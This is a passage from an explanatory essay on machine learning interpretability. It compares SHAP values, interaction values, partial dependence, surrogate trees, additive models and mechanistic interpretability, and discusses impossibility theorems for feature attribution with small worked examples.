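Lundberg and colleagues argue that a simple model can also be harder to interpret than a complex one. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then varied how curved the effect of body mass index was. As the curvature increased, a linear model began to put weight on irrelevant features, even at degrees of curvature where it was as accurate as boosted trees. This is a good argument against fitting straight lines to curved effects, but a weaker one against additive models, which can fit the curve.

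Reading the parts of a model separately can also mislead, because a feature's weight can depend on which other features the model includes. Molnar describes a linear model of house prices with a negative weight for the number of rooms. The weight makes sense only because the model also includes floor area, and at a fixed floor area, more rooms means smaller rooms. Lipton makes a similar point about vaccination and flu, where the sign of the weight can depend on whether the model includes old age or infancy. There can also be much more to read as features are added, since every pair of features can add a surface.

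### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what individual units or groups of units in a neural network compute and how later layers use the results. They can test an explanation by switching off a unit or changing its value and checking whether the output responds as expected.

Two small networks show what this can add. Let $r(z)$ be $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, a common building block of neural networks. Both of the following reproduce the fever-and-cough model:

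$$A = 80\,r(F + C - 1) \qquad B = 40F + 40C - 40\,r(F - C) - 40\,r(C - F)$$

The networks give the same output for each of the four kinds of patient, so their SHAP values, interaction values and clusters are identical. Suppose the clinic then starts to record how severe each symptom is, from 0 to 1. For a patient who scores 0.5 on both symptoms, network A outputs 0 and network B outputs 40. An analyst can predict this difference from the formulas, but not from the explanations of the original patients alone.

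Switching off units also distinguishes the networks. Without the unit $r(F - C)$, network B's output for a patient with only a fever rises from 0 to 40, and its output for the other three kinds of patient stays the same. Network A has no unit like this.

Real networks are far larger, so researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time. Such an explanation covers inputs outside the sample, but it is closer to Molnar's modular level than to his holistic one. It also requires access to the network's internal values, while sampling methods for SHAP need only its outputs. The two approaches can be combined. Butler and colleagues measured interactions between attention heads and found which heads affected accuracy jointly, and a mechanistic study could then examine what those heads compute.

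The internal calculation of a tree ensemble is already readable, since every split is a plain comparison such as "age over 50". But there can be a million splits, which makes the whole model hard to understand.

### Coverage, faithfulness and size

The table compares the accounts on four tests.

| Account | Inputs outside the sample | Faithfulness to the model | What a person has to hold in mind | Output after a change in input |
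|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of SHAP values | Need new explanations | Exact totals for each person, but cluster averages can mislead | One profile per cluster | Not given |
| SHAP interaction values | Need new explanations | Exact totals, with larger interactions mixed in | One matrix per person | Not given in general |
| SAGE | Not covered | Describes accuracy on one dataset | One number per feature | Not given |
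| Partial dependence | Covered along the plotted features | Exact averages that can hide interactions | One curve per feature, plus any surfaces | Average change only |
| Surrogate | Covered, but fidelity there is usually unknown | Depends on fidelity | One or more small models | Given where the surrogate is accurate |
| Additive model with pairs | Covered | Exact, if it is the model in use | All curves and surfaces | Given |
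| Mechanistic account | Covered for the behaviour it explains | Testable by changing internal values | Depends on the behaviour | Given for that behaviour |

Coverage matters even for explanations of people in the sample. Hiabu and colleagues point out that two models can agree on every realistic input and still have different interventional SHAP values, because the calculation also uses unrealistic combinations of features. They cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who used this to hide a model's reliance on protected features such as ethnicity. Partial dependence plots average over the same combinations, so they don't solve the problem. With an additive model, readers can at least see how it behaves on those inputs.

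*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives an example in which path-dependent SHAP values rank features differently in two trees that compute the same function. This is a problem for an account of how the output responds to the inputs, because such an account should be the same for both trees. A mechanistic account should distinguish the trees, since it describes how they work.

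An account of the whole model is hard to make both faithful and short. A complete decomposition can have too many components to read, and a short tree leaves out whatever it can't represent. Clusters are compact because they describe only the sample rather than the whole input space.

### Predicting the output after a change

People often want an explanation so they can answer what-if questions, such as whether an applicant would get a loan if they earned more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that a large family of explanations, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail to answer such questions. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input.

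The theorems assume that the explanation is *complete*, meaning that the credits add up to the prediction minus a reference value, and *linear*, meaning that the credits for the sum of two models are the sums of their credits. They also assume that the class of possible models is "moderately rich", a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, inferring a model's behaviour from the explanation can be no better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing the model near one input, detecting whether it relies on features it shouldn't, and advising people how to get a different decision.

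An example with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose patients' ages range evenly from 20 to 80. Model A adds half a point of risk for every year of age. Model B subtracts one point for every year between a patient's age and 50. In model A, a 60-year-old is 10 years above the average age, so the SHAP value is +5. In model B, the same patient loses 10 points, while the average patient loses 15, so the SHAP value is again +5. A year later, the patient's risk is half a point higher under model A and one point lower under model B.

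The same construction works on larger models. SHAP is linear and complete, so adding a curve in one feature to any model doesn't change a person's interventional SHAP values if the curve is zero at that person's value and zero on average. But the curve can be steep at that value and slope either way, so for a model in which raising the feature raises the output, there is another with the same explanation in which raising it lowers the output. Anyone who predicts the direction from the explanation alone has to give the same answer for both models and is wrong about one of them.

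Interaction values don't help in this case. The added curve involves only one feature, so it leaves every pairwise value unchanged, and it contributes nothing to the main effect at that point.

The result holds only for classes of models that contain such curves. In a linear model, a positive SHAP value for an above-average feature always means that raising the feature raises the output. The theorems also show only that inference can fail, not that it usually does for models people train.

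Explaining many people reduces the problem. Dependence plots would show a rising line for one model and a peak at 50 for the other, making models A and B easy to tell apart. But this works because the SHAP values of neighbouring patients reveal their predictions. Where the data are sparse, or where a person's neighbours differ in several features at once, the plots may not be enough to distinguish the models.

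Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether a 60-year-old's risk will rise next year, an analyst can change the age to 61 and look at the new output. Two of the most convincing checks in earlier studies also changed the input. Oh switched people's smoking status in a model of insurance charges, and Lapuschkin and colleagues cut a source tag out of horse photographs. Explanations are still useful for deciding which changes to try, because a model with 79 features has too many possible changes to test them all.

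*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes a type of neural network that gives credit to groups of features, plays down the theorems. It summarises them as the unsurprising claim that a linear explanation can't capture a model made of many linear pieces. Its own result is that crediting single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it presents crediting groups as a way forward.

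The summary understates the problem, because model B has just two linear pieces. Grouping features doesn't solve it either, since models A and B each have only one feature. The only possible group is that feature, and its credit is still +5 in both models. Groups may well be better for describing correlated features, but answering a question about change still requires running the model.

### Measuring what people understand

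Lipton's definition suggests testing understanding directly by giving people an input and asking them for the output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this in a survey with multiple-choice questions about the output of mathematical formulas. The survey measured decomposability by asking how a formula behaves when one variable changes within a range. The paper notes that there is no standard procedure, and describes an earlier study that measured the distance between people's estimates and the output of a linear model.

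The user studies by Lundberg and colleagues compared explanation methods with the way people divided the credit in 12 scenarios based on simple models. SHAP values agreed with the human consensus in all 12, and the older Saabas values did not. This shows that people find SHAP's division reasonable, but the studies did not test whether it helps them predict what the model will do.

The fever-and-cough model shows why the two can differ. Someone who knows only that each symptom gets 30 points might expect the output to fall from 80 to 50 if the cough went away, but it falls to 0. Someone who also saw the interaction values would be warned that simple subtraction won't work, but would still need to know how to use those values.

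Researchers could test whether clusters improve understanding by giving one group of participants the cluster profiles and another group partial dependence plots or a small surrogate tree. Both groups would then predict the model's output for new cases and for changed inputs. The second task is important because participants could learn to recognise high-risk patients from the profiles without learning what would lower those patients' predicted risk.

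### Building upwards from local explanations

Lundberg and colleagues argue that the bottom-up approach shows global patterns while keeping each explanation faithful to the model. A surrogate tree that is kept small can miss a rare effect, and an importance score can average it away. A table of individual explanations preserves such effects. In the mortality data, for example, it shows that some medical measurements greatly raised the predicted risk of a few people.

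Lundberg and colleagues also tested the quality of individual explanations. Exact SHAP values for trees performed best overall across 21 measures and three types of model, on the kidney data and two synthetic datasets. They designed the measures themselves, so an independent benchmark would be stronger evidence. Their case also relies on speed. They estimate that sampling methods would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain the kidney dataset and more than three years to compute its interactions.

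Hiabu and colleagues object that a collection of SHAP values doesn't describe what any one feature does, because each value depends on the person's other features too. They add that a local explanation that specifies every interaction is already a global one.

A decomposition limited to small groups of features covers every input but omits interactions among larger groups, whereas a set of SHAP explanations includes the effect of every interaction in its totals but covers only the people in the sample. For a model with a few dozen small interactions, the decomposition seems the better choice because one set of curves and surfaces applies to everyone. For a model with hundreds of features and many large interactions, a complete decomposition is impractical, and explanations of a well-chosen sample may be the most detailed description available.
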